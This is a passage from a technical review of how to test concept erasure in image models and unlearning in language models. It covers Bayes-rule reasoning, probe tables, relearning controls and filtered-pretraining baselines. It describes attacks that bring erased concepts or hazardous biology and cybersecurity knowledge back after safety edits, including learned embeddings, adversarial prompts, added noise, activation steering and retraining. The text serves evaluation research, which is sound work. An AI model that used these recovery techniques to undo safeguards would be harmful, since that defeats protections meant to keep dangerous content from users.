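Lu and colleagues propose two mechanisms that could stop an edited model from drawing a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers the image, but the model may still contain the information needed to draw the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely under any prompt, while prompts can still steer the image.

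Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, helps to separate the two:

P(picture | prompt) ∝ P(picture) · P(prompt | picture).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how likely the model is to draw the picture with no prompt, and the second is how well the prompt fits the picture. Suppose dogs appear in 1% of a model's unprompted pictures, and the prompt "dog" fits a picture of a dog 10,000 times as well as it fits any other picture. The prompt then produces a dog 99% of the time.

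An avoidance edit might reduce the factor by which the prompt multiplies the odds of a dog from 10,000 to 1. The prompt would then produce a dog 1% of the time, the same as no prompt at all. A destructive edit might cut the chance of a dog without a prompt from 1% to one in a billion. The prompt would still multiply the odds by 10,000, but only about one picture in 100,000 would show a dog. The model would usually draw whatever else fits the prompt best, perhaps a wolf.

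Both edits would do well in a test with ordinary prompts, but other probes should distinguish them. A model that only avoids dogs should still draw one when given any other cue that leads towards it, such as half a photograph of a dog, while a model whose concept of a dog has been destroyed should keep drawing the same substitute whatever the cue.

### Seven methods under several probes

Lu and colleagues tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used seven methods to erase the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol and ten objects, including churches, parachutes and golf balls. Two of the methods were UCE and gradient ascent, and two were versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes other layers. The fifth method, RECE, repeatedly finds embeddings that still produce the concept and erases those too. The sixth, the task vector method,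 trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The seventh, STEREO, searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model to resist them.

The table shows how often the classifier ResNet-50 ranked the erased object first. It leaves out the styles, which ResNet-50 can't recognise.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Added noise | Original model draws first 5 steps | Original model draws first 10 steps |
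|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

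With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful. With an embedding learned from 100 pictures, ESD-x's rate rises from 3.6% to 65.9%, while gradient ascent's stays at 0.6%. This contrast is better evidence than the high rate alone, because if an embedding could carry everything needed to draw a church, the same search should have worked on the gradient-ascent model too. ESD-x's model therefore probably supplied much of that information itself. However, the gradient-ascent model is an imperfect substitute for a model that was never taught the concept. It also became worse at drawing unrelated things, which may partly explain why it fails to draw churches.

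The last two columns come from a test that runs the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model for the rest. The unedited model scores 78.0% when it runs all 50 steps. STEREO scores only 6.3% against learned embeddings, but 21.2% when the original model runs the first 10 steps. Its training focused on adversarial prompts, so it may have left other ways to generate the concept.

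The unfinished picture contains some information about the object, and STEREO's rate is only 3.2% after 5 steps. But gradient ascent also reaches only 3.2% after 10 steps, so the unfinished picture alone doesn't determine the result. An attacker can easily run this test on an erased version of a public model, because the original can be downloaded.

### Why the inpainting scores look alike

Another test, called inpainting, has the erased model fill in a square blanked out of the middle of a picture of the concept. The unedited model scored 77.7%, and the seven erased models scored between 61.7% and 69.1%. Even gradient ascent, which hardly ever produced the object in the other tests, scored 61.7%.

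The scores are close because ResNet-50 graded the whole picture, and the square was only 225 by 225 pixels in a picture of 512 by 512, or 19% of the area. If a church's tower and roof are still visible around the edges, the classifier may recognise a church whatever the model draws in the middle. A tester can measure how much the surroundings contribute by filling the square with plain grey and grading the result. If pictures with the grey square score 60%, a model that scores 62% has added very little.

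It is better to grade only the part the model drew. Lu and colleagues did this with CLIP, and the average similarity was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The task vector method scored 25.9 and produced a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, although it had resisted learned embeddings. However, the visible part of the painting shows which colours and brushstrokes to continue. A model that was never trained on a Van Gogh might produce a fair imitation, so inpainting is weaker evidence for a style than for an object the square hides completely.

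### Added noise and substitute pictures

Lu and colleagues also added extra noise after every denoising step. If a model has only learned to steer away from a concept, the noise might push the picture back towards it. The only input this test needs is the concept's name, without example pictures or a search for a special prompt.

However, the program made 24 pictures for each prompt, with different amounts of noise, and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. At ESD-x's ordinary rate of 3.6%, 24 independent pictures would include at least one of the object 59% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the 30.7% in the table. To isolate the effect of the noise, a tester should compare this result with the best of 24 ordinary pictures.

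The paper offers a mathematical argument that adding noise gives a positive chance of recovering an erased concept. But the argument assumes that traces of the concept remain in the model, which is what is being tested. With random noise, even a model that was never taught the concept has a tiny chance of producing almost any picture, so how often the concept appears matters more than whether it appears at all.

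ESD-x's rate was 20.4% with DDPM, a standard procedure that adds a moderate amount of noise at each step. People who run an open model can choose this setting, so a tester should repeat the ordinary-prompt test with each of the common generation settings before trying anything more elaborate.

To see what replaces an erased concept, Lu and colleagues generated pictures at increasing strengths of erasure. Gradient ascent and the task vector method often settled on one consistent substitute, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures. This matches the predictions, but the consistency of the pictures isn't a reliable way to identify the mechanism. Concept Ablation, for example, redirects a character to a chosen substitute by design, so it could produce consistent pictures without destroying anything. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent substitutes.

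The final version of the study adds a small classifier that learns to recognise the concept in unfinished pictures. At each step, the program adjusts the picture slightly to make the classifier more confident that the concept is present. Lu and colleagues report that this revealed traces of the concept in models where other probes had failed to. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so some of the information may come from the classifier rather than the image model.

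They conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is strong for UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u and RECE, because the concept returned under several quite different probes. Showing that any method destroys a concept is harder. Gradient ascent resisted nearly every probe, but a badly damaged model would too, and STEREO and the task vector method don't fit clearly into either avoidance or destruction.

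### Why the starting noise has to be likely

Latent inversion can reproduce even a scrambled picture of a church, so Rusanovsky and colleagues measure both how closely the erased model reproduces a picture and how likely the starting noise is. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

They measure reproduction with PSNR, a scale based on the error in each pixel, and treat 25 decibels or more as high quality. At 25 decibels, the typical error is about 5.6% of the full brightness range. The erased models met this standard, so by this measure alone none of the nine methods had removed anything. Smooth subjects such as nudity and parachutes scored higher than churches and Van Gogh paintings, which contain more fine detail, so PSNR isn't a good guide to which concept a model retains best.

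The second measure is the score that showed the scrambled church's noise to be unusual. The starting noise z consists of d = 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and its score is

negative log-likelihood = (d/2) · ln 2π + ½ · Σ zᵢ².

If the starting noise needed to reproduce an image of a church scores far outside the range of randomly drawn noise, ordinary generation will almost never start from similar noise, so the model's ability to reproduce the church matters little in practice.

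Noise with a typical score can still encode a picture. The score depends only on the sum of the squares of the noise's 16,384 numbers, so reordering them doesn't change it. Noise that contains the faint outline of a church can therefore get a typical score, as long as its numbers are the right size overall.

To compare methods, Rusanovsky and colleagues also invert ordinary photographs that don't show the erased concept. They then calculate

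relative distance = D(erased concept, random noise) / D(ordinary photographs, random noise),

where D is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to shift to match the other. A value near 1 means that noise for the erased concept is about as typical as noise for anything else. A large value means that the edit has made the concept much less likely. An illustration of successful forgetting in the paper has a relative distance of 43. The highest value in the experiments was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many values were similar to those of the unmodified model.

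This is good evidence that the edits barely changed the route from noise to picture. It is weaker evidence that the models retained the concept, because a model never trained on churches might also score close to 1. Rusanovsky and colleagues count a picture as remembered even if the model can produce it only by generalising, so under their definition that model could "remember" a church too. The relative distance can also miss damage because it is a ratio, which stays at 1 if an edit makes the noise for churches and for ordinary photographs equally unlikely.

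They also found several distant starting points for the same picture, and suggest that completely erasing a concept may be intractable. That seems right if erasure means that no likely starting noise can produce the concept, but a developer who only needs to match a model that was never taught the concept has an easier task.

### Restoring a concept from inside the network

A tester can also change the model's activations while it generates an image, rather than changing the input. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that represents these activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as fur. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses such features to test six erasure methods on 13 concepts.

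They start with pairs of prompts that describe the same scene but name different things, such as a cat and a dog. They keep only cases in which the original model draws the cat and the erased model doesn't. They train autoencoders on the original model's activations at three places in the network, and at each place they select ten features whose response to "cat" has weakened after erasure. From the original model's responses, they calculate a fixed direction d and add it to the erased model's activations at every step:

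new activation = old activation + α · d.

They choose the strength α using one set of scenes and test it on another. As a control, they repeat the test with a direction that puts the same values on random features. A concept counts as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passes a statistical test.

Of 78 combinations of concept and erasure method, 67 had enough suitable cases to test. The researchers recovered the concept in 40 of them: 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos. After UCE had erased cats, for example, they returned in 76% of pictures with the chosen features and in none with the random ones. Pikachu returned in at most 25% of pictures, whichever method had erased it.

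The total of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing places in the network, using the same test scenes, and counted a success under either one. Separately, the rules recovered 22 and 37. They describe these results as exploratory and ran a new test on cats erased with UCE, with all the settings fixed beforehand. The cat returned in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with 0 of 48 for random features. The difference probably isn't due to luck, but it is under 15 percentage points, short of their own 20-point margin, and the recovery rate is far below the earlier 76%.

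The detector also accepted some pictures that had a cat's fur but no cat. People who checked a sample found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

The direction comes from the original model, so it carries information about cats and can even make one appear when the prompt doesn't mention a cat. Shi and colleagues therefore don't claim to have measured how much the erased model retains. But the direction also worked in scenes that weren't used to calculate it, so the rest of the network must still be able to turn a general signal for "cat" into a particular cat.

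For some methods, a tester can confirm part of this without generating any images, by comparing the edited model's weights with the original's. Five of the six methods the researchers tested, including UCE and ESD-x, had changed only the cross-attention layers, so the other layers still contained whatever they had learned about cats. If most layers are unchanged, a claim that the edit removed the concept from the whole model is hard to believe.

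A concept that does not return may still be in the model. In another comparison on cats, a different method of choosing features succeeded in 21 of 48 pictures, while the researchers' own method succeeded in 8. For artistic styles, a simpler direction calculated without an autoencoder restored the style in 37% of pictures on average, compared with 24% for the main method. Pikachu's low rates could therefore mean that the chosen features don't represent characters well.

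When Shi and colleagues allowed the added-noise test only one picture per prompt instead of the best of 24, it restored the concept in just 4% of cases. They used partly different methods and concepts, but the result is further reason to think that much of the test's success comes from repeated attempts.

### What further training brings back

A relearning test trains a model a little more after erasure and measures how quickly the concept returns. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tried this on six erasure methods and several diffusion models. In one of its tests, the training used a few pictures of the concept. The paper reports that minimal training restored the concepts with high fidelity, and concludes that the methods had only suppressed them. Weng and colleagues cite a similar finding by George and colleagues, who revived erased concepts by fine-tuning on a few samples.

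This is a serious weakness for someone who wants to prevent the pictures. But it doesn't clearly show that the model remembered anything, because people routinely teach image models new faces and characters from a handful of pictures. A fair test has to compare relearning the erased concept with learning one the model has never seen.

Suppose the company in the running example is considering letting customers fine-tune its model. It could reuse the unpublished character it commissioned as a control for its search. Using the same settings, it would train one copy of the erased model on ten pictures of the studio's character and another on ten pictures of the unpublished one.

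| Training steps | Studio's character | New character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 45% | 4% |
| 200 | 80% | 38% |
| 800 | 92% | 90% |

In these invented results, both characters reach about 90% after 800 steps, so measuring only at the end would show no difference. The 41-point gap after 50 steps suggests that the model had retained some information about the studio's character. The company should repeat the test with several new characters, since some designs are easier to learn than others.

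Training on harmless pictures is an even better test of avoidance. The company could fine-tune the erased model on landscapes, after checking that none of them shows the character, and then repeat its ordinary prompts for the character. The landscapes couldn't teach the model what the character looks like. If the hit rate still rose from 0.02% to 5%, the likely explanation would be that the new training had undone a small change that kept the model from producing the character. This would also mean that customers could restore the character by accident.

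### Models trained on filtered data

If a developer filters a concept out of the training data well enough, the model never learns it, so there is no knowledge to suppress or erase. Filtering may fall short in practice. In Friedrich and colleagues' *No Safe Dose*, the classifier used to filter the training data still flagged 15.6% of the finished model's outputs.

Some of those flags may be false alarms caused by malformed pictures. But the classifier may also have let unsafe pictures into the training data, or the model may have combined harmless things into something unsafe. So if an erased model still produces some flagged pictures, a tester can't conclude from this alone that erasure left behind knowledge that filtering would have kept out.

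A tester could also check the probes on models trained with different shares of unsafe pictures, like those of Friedrich and colleagues. If a probe elicits nudity about as often from a model trained with no unsafe pictures as from one trained with many, it is mostly measuring what the input supplies.

### Newer image models

Nearly all these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, in which text enters through separate cross-attention layers. Many newer models, such as FLUX.1, are diffusion transformers, which usually process the text and the unfinished picture together in the same layers. An edit that only changes cross-attention has no exact equivalent in these models, so the success rates for UCE and ESD-x don't apply to them.

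There is little direct evidence about transformers. Shi and colleagues ran a small test on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, after erasing English springer spaniels from it. The spaniel returned in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and in 8 of 48 with random ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the test covered only one concept and one erasure method, so it doesn't show whether erased concepts are as easy to restore in transformers.

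The distinction between avoidance and destruction should still apply, because Bayes' rule holds for any model that generates pictures from prompts, but testers will need to adapt the probes. A model that draws a picture in only four steps can't start with 5 or 10 steps from the original model, though the original could draw the first one or two. A model that produces a picture piece by piece may have no starting noise to search. In that case, a tester with access to both models could let the original produce the first tenth of the picture and the erased model the rest, then measure how often the concept returns.

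## Testing whether a language model has lost information or withholds it

A language model can stop giving a fact that its weights still contain, just as an image model can stop drawing dogs and still be able to draw them. Facts are in one respect easier to test than pictures, because a fact such as a birth year has one right answer. A tester can calculate the probability that the model assigns to that answer and compare it with the probability assigned by a model that never learned the fact.

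### Four diagnostics

A language model represents each token of text as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a stack of layers, or blocks, updates in turn. After the last block, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget that Anna Reyes, an invented person, was born in Paris. A tester can look for the fact in four ways.

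A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a person's city of birth from weighted sums of the numbers inside the model. To train one, the tester runs the prompt "Anna Reyes was born in the city of", records the list of numbers after one of the blocks, and does the same for many other people. The tester then has to try the classifier on people left out of training, because it could have memorised the cities of the people it was trained on. If it does better than chance on the people left out, the model still encodes their cities at that block.

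To use the logit lens, the tester takes the list of numbers after a middle block and converts it into next-token probabilities as if it had come from the last block. Repeating this after every block shows where the answer appears and disappears. If Paris is probable two-thirds of the way through and improbable at the end, the later blocks are suppressing it.

The tester can also compare the model's final probability for "Paris" with that of a model that was never taught the fact. This needs no access to the model's internal numbers. A much higher probability suggests that the fact remains, while a much lower one suggests that unlearning has suppressed the answer.

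The last diagnostic is a relearning test, which works as it does for image models. What it shows depends on the training data.

### Training on some facts and testing others

As with images, training a model on the forgotten material teaches it that material, so a correct answer afterwards is poor evidence that the model had kept the fact. Deeb and Roger (2024) add in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that there is no reliable baseline for how quickly a model should relearn something it has truly lost. Their test trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and asks about others.

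They define removal using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and Y the answer to a question, removal means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

For example, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same, apart from chance differences, as if the organization had been founded in 1949.

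To estimate this, Deeb and Roger divide the facts into five groups, apply unlearning to all five, then retrain the model on four and test it on the fifth. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help in guessing when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. Retraining can then improve the test answers only by undoing general suppression of this kind of fact. Independence also lets them retrain for much longer than they could if the training facts might reveal the test answers.

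Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights. Some of the facts came from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cut the biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785 so that the remaining ones were independent of each other. They used three unlearning methods: gradient difference, which adds a retain set to gradient ascent; RMU, which scrambles the model's internal numbers for the material to be forgotten; and training the model on wrong answers.

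They measured a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on web-scale text, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept most of the model's other abilities. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 70.4%. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so the unlearned model would be 45.4 points above chance, about 83% of the original model's 55.

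The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so there was little sign that these two methods had left hidden knowledge. An earlier version of the experiment had seemed to recover the birthdays, but a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find that a few names appeared twice with different dates, and the result reversed when they replaced the duplicates.

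They also built a model in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They trained just the first half of its layers on birthdays, then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half. Its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

A low score still doesn't prove that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some might not uncover the rest. The design also doesn't suit abilities such as programming, which can't easily be divided into independent pieces.

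### Checking the diagnostics on known cases

A diagnostic should first work on models whose contents the tester already knows. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models from GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million). Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each one of 12 birth cities. The models had to learn the cities of 108 people, then forget those of 48 and keep those of the other 60. No model learned the cities of the remaining 48 people.

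The "present" model still has the facts. The "absent" models started from the same base model and had the same training, except that it left out the 48 people to be forgotten. The "suppressed" models learned everything and were then trained with the unlearning method NPO while their lower blocks were frozen. The frozen blocks compute the same numbers as before, so whatever they encoded about the cities is still there.

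Kaleem compared models with similar levels of forgetting and damage. Each had to answer at most 15% of the forgotten questions correctly and keep at least 80% of its accuracy on the retained ones, and its perplexity on ordinary text could rise by no more than 20%. For each diagnostic, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten person scores higher in the tested model than in an absent model. A value of 0.5 means the diagnostic doesn't distinguish the two models.

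Answers alone barely separated the suppressed models from the absent one, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 on the training questions and 0.51 to 0.58 on paraphrases. The internal diagnostics and the relearning test separated them much better, as the second column of the table shows. The other columns give results for ordinary NPO and RMU, with no frozen lower layers.

| Diagnostic | Suppressed models | NPO on GPT-2 | NPO on Qwen3 | RMU on Qwen3 |
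|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, highest middle-layer value | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

In the relearning test, Kaleem trained each model on half of the people it was meant to forget and measured how much it improved on the other half. As a control, Kaleem also trained models on people they had never been taught about, to account for improvement that came from practising the questions.

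### Where the diagnostics disagree

The probes indicated that NPO and RMU had removed the cities, but the relearning test indicated that something remained. Kaleem concludes that a method can erase the pattern a linear probe detects without erasing whatever makes relearning fast, perhaps because the weights are still close to those that held the facts. Probe accuracy at chance is therefore not enough to show removal.

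The evidence is clearer for RMU than for NPO. With 48 people in each group, chance alone would put the AUROC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of comparisons if the scores are independent. RMU's relearning score of 0.82 is far outside that range, and so is one of NPO's two scores on GPT-2, but NPO's scores on Qwen3 are all inside it. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one absent model, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between absent models. All three NPO runs scored above 0.5, which suggests faster relearning, but Kaleem's phrase "much faster" is too strong for Qwen3.

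The probability of the answer gave the most consistent result. On GPT-2, the absent model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about 1 in 8,000. The NPO models averaged −33 and −36, or less than 1 in 100 trillion. Part of this drop is general damage, because NPO also lowered the probability of cities arbitrarily assigned to people the model had never been taught about. But the probability of the forgotten people's cities fell by a further factor of about 3,000 to 20,000.

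A model that has lost the information about where someone was born should not rule out the right city in particular. If it does, it still contains information about the answer by Deeb and Roger's definition. Someone who can see the probabilities might even guess the city by choosing the least likely one.

This diagnostic shows that a model differs from one that was never taught the fact, but not that the fact is recoverable. It gave similar scores to the suppressed models, which certainly held the facts, and to the models treated with NPO and RMU, which may have held less. It can also miss suppression of just the right strength. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, took models that knew a set of invented facts and subtracted a fixed amount from the scores the models gave the correct answers. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every output-based test,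 although its knowledge was intact.

Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung for the same gap, but the cited figure shows the opposite. Some models that looked well unlearned had a *lower* loss on new phrasings of the forgotten facts than a model that had never learned them. A lower loss means a higher probability, so those models had retained knowledge. Another of Yang and Yeung's results does agree with Kaleem's, since gradient ascent and NPO often made the forgotten answers much less likely than retraining did. They also measured how much the answers' log-probabilities change when a developer retrains the comparison model. The 90th percentile of these changes was about 0.9 in a typical family of models, but 2.9 in one family. A tester who has only one never-taught model could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of unlearning.

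Another common measure did badly on Kaleem's known cases. It divides how far unlearning moves the model's internal numbers for forgotten people by how far it moves them for others, and a ratio of at least 1.5 counts as targeted forgetting. On GPT-2, the ratio was below 1.5 for a procedure that provably removes all the information a linear probe can read, while a suppressed Qwen3 model met the threshold.

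*Compared to What?* is a small, single-author study of small models and invented facts with single-token answers. It covers only one way of hiding knowledge, which may favour probes and the logit lens because the facts remain in the frozen layers, where these methods can detect them. Gradient difference never met the limits on damage, and two of the three NPO runs on Qwen3 needed a looser limit. Kaleem also reports that a software error in an earlier version misread the position of words in padded prompts. The error made the present GPT-2 model appear to contain only 38% of the facts to be forgotten, when it contained all of them. Running every test on the present model first would catch such errors.

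### When a test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues object that relearning tests can teach a model what they are meant to recover, even when the training and test questions differ. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark and used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions considerably raised its accuracy on others. Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so it must have learned patterns that the questions shared.

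Yang and Yeung's results support this. They examined a version of Phi-1.5 trained on TOFU with the authors to be forgotten removed. It still predicted the answers about those authors quite well, with a loss of roughly 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 for new questions of the same kind. Multiple-choice questions can also leak answers in other ways. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

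Relearning tests can also miss knowledge. Feng and colleagues used NPO to unlearn hazardous biology from multiple-choice questions and RMU to unlearn it from ordinary text, then retrained both models on each format. Relearning generally took fewer examples when its format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know which format the developer used may therefore choose the wrong one and find nothing.

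The result also depends on how the tester scores answers. After retraining, the models regained about their original accuracy when the tester checked which letter, A to D, was most probable, but much less of it when the tester compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after NPO. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest text that would make a model produce each correct answer. After NPO, this was harder than in the original model when the answer was a letter, but easier when it was free text.

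They propose two principles. Minimal information injection means a test should add as little information to the model as possible, whether through prompts or training. Downstream task awareness means the test should cover the ways people will actually use the model. In practice, they recommend reporting results for several formats side by side.

### How far controls answer the objection

To measure how much the test itself teaches, researchers can give the same training to a model that never learned the information. Deeb and Roger did this for the invented birthdays, and Kaleem did it for birth cities. The birthdays and cities were random, so training on some people's answers couldn't reveal other people's, and it helped the control models little. These experiments therefore largely satisfy the first principle.

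But Deeb and Roger had no such control for facts learned in pretraining, on which their 88% figure is based, so someone could argue that retraining taught the model to spot likely answers. Comparing it with the original model doesn't rule this out, because the original already knew the facts. Feng and colleagues cite a result that is harder to explain this way. Earlier researchers had used RMU to reduce a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Those examples weren't about the forgotten material, so they can hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions.

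A control model that was never taught the facts protects against false alarms, but the test can still miss knowledge that the unlearned model has. If the training uses the wrong format, neither model will improve, and the unlearned model will appear to have lost the facts even if it still has them. The tester therefore also needs a model that is known to be hiding the facts, such as Kaleem's suppressed models or Deeb and Roger's half-frozen one. If the test can't bring the facts back in that model, failing to bring them back in the unlearned model is only weak evidence that they are gone.

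Controls don't remove the need to test in more than one format. A model may reveal a fact in free text but not in multiple-choice questions, or the reverse, so the tester has to use both formats. Controls also can't fix a benchmark whose answers are too easy to infer. On TOFU, a model that was never taught the facts already does well, which leaves little room to detect what an unlearned model has kept.

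### Relearning in larger models

Newer studies have run relearning tests on models more than ten times the size of Kaleem's. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on questions about the forgotten material, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities, so a ranking based on relearning alone would have rated them the most secure.

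*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained Llama 2 models on the TOFU answers they were supposed to have forgotten. Because this training itself teaches the answers, the test included a model retrained without them for comparison. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training relearned the answers faster than the retrained model learned them, which suggests that they had kept some of the information. The paper's own method did better than these but not as well as retraining.

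The training settings can determine whether the test recovers anything. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), steps that were too small recovered nothing, and steps that were too large destroyed the model. With SGD, a standard training algorithm, no model recovered anything. A developer could therefore make a method look robust by choosing weak settings. The tester should try a range of settings and confirm that at least one recovers the facts from a model known to suppress them.

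The gain in accuracy can also mislead. A model that rises from 25% to 60% gains more than one that rises from 45% to 60%, but both end at the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models with nearly the same accuracy before relearning and similar damage to their general language ability. It uses Deeb and Roger's test and finds that its addition to an existing method still reduces how much accuracy relearning restores.

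Some unlearning methods now resist relearning fairly well when the retraining facts differ from the test facts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. With a competing method designed to resist this kind of relearning, the score rose to 58% on the paper's own measure. The developers were testing their own method, and an outsider might find stronger retraining settings. Some of the nine correct answers could also be guesses, so it would help to compare them with the score of a model that was never taught the topics.

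### Models trained on filtered data

To get a model that was never taught something usually learned in pretraining, testers have to repeat the whole of pretraining, which few can afford. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology, using models with 6.9 billion weights. A program searched the training data for terms linked to the topic, such as "pathogen", and their strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They trained the filtered models and an unfiltered one on the same amount of text, and found no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

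O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed topics, for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training much better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal numbers for harmful material much as RMU does. The researchers report that a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo other safeguards added after pretraining.

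Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles reveals more about hidden knowledge. It quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. General articles evidently don't teach this material, so the models with circuit breaking must already have contained the knowledge that came back. This comparison provides the control that Deeb and Roger's tests of pretrained facts lacked, though only for one topic and a different unlearning method.

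O'Brien and colleagues also guarded against guessable questions by dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone, and by running a second test that scored each answer separately without showing the model the others. One attack, which altered the models' internal numbers, worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in the multiple-choice test but not in the second one. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models to exploit the multiple-choice format. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions might have concluded that filtering had left the knowledge in place.

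A filtered model is an imperfect reference. The filter may miss some relevant documents, and it also removes harmless biology, so the model differs from one that lacks only the hazardous facts. The filtered models could still answer questions about a relevant abstract when the researchers put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined attacker could run it for longer.

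### Private facts and memorised passages

These diagnostics suit private facts better than memorised text. A birth year or home town is a short answer with a limited number of alternatives, so the tester can train a probe to predict it and use the logit lens to follow it through the layers. The held-out relearning test requires facts that are independent of each other, and different people's details mostly are, provided the tester keeps members of one household in the same group. The model may still guess or infer the answer, so the tester needs the never-taught comparison here too.

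The probabilistic extraction test described earlier may be enough to show that a model still has a long passage, because such a passage is almost impossible to guess. But a low probability doesn't show that the passage is gone, since lowering the probability of a single token can hide all of it. In the earlier example, a model produces a 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time, with a probability of 90% for each token. If unlearning lowers only the first token's probability to 0.01%, the passage's probability falls to about 1 in 1.7 million. A user who includes that token in the prompt still has a 0.6% chance of getting the other 49. A tester should therefore check each token's probability and start the prompt at several points in the passage.

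Relearning tests on text also need a different split between training and test data. Half of a novel reveals the characters, the style and much of the plot of the other half, so training on some chapters and testing on others would teach the model part of the answer. It is safer to train on some of the forgotten books and test on others, after checking that they don't quote each other.

Private data and books usually enter a model during pretraining, while benchmarks such as TOFU add invented facts afterwards by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's birthday results suggest that fine-tuned facts can be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, so success on such a benchmark may not carry over to real records.

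*Hubble* (2025) avoids this problem by inserting the material during pretraining. It provides models with 8 billion weights, trained with and without passages from little-read books and facts about people, so testers can compare a model that learned the material with one that didn't. Unlearning should make the first model match the second on the inserted material while keeping its own performance on everything else. *Hubble* tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, and none achieved this for either the books or the personal facts.

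## Measuring what else the method damaged

A model that outputs only random noise would pass every suppression test but be useless, so testers also measure collateral damage, which is how much the suppression method harms the model's wanted abilities.

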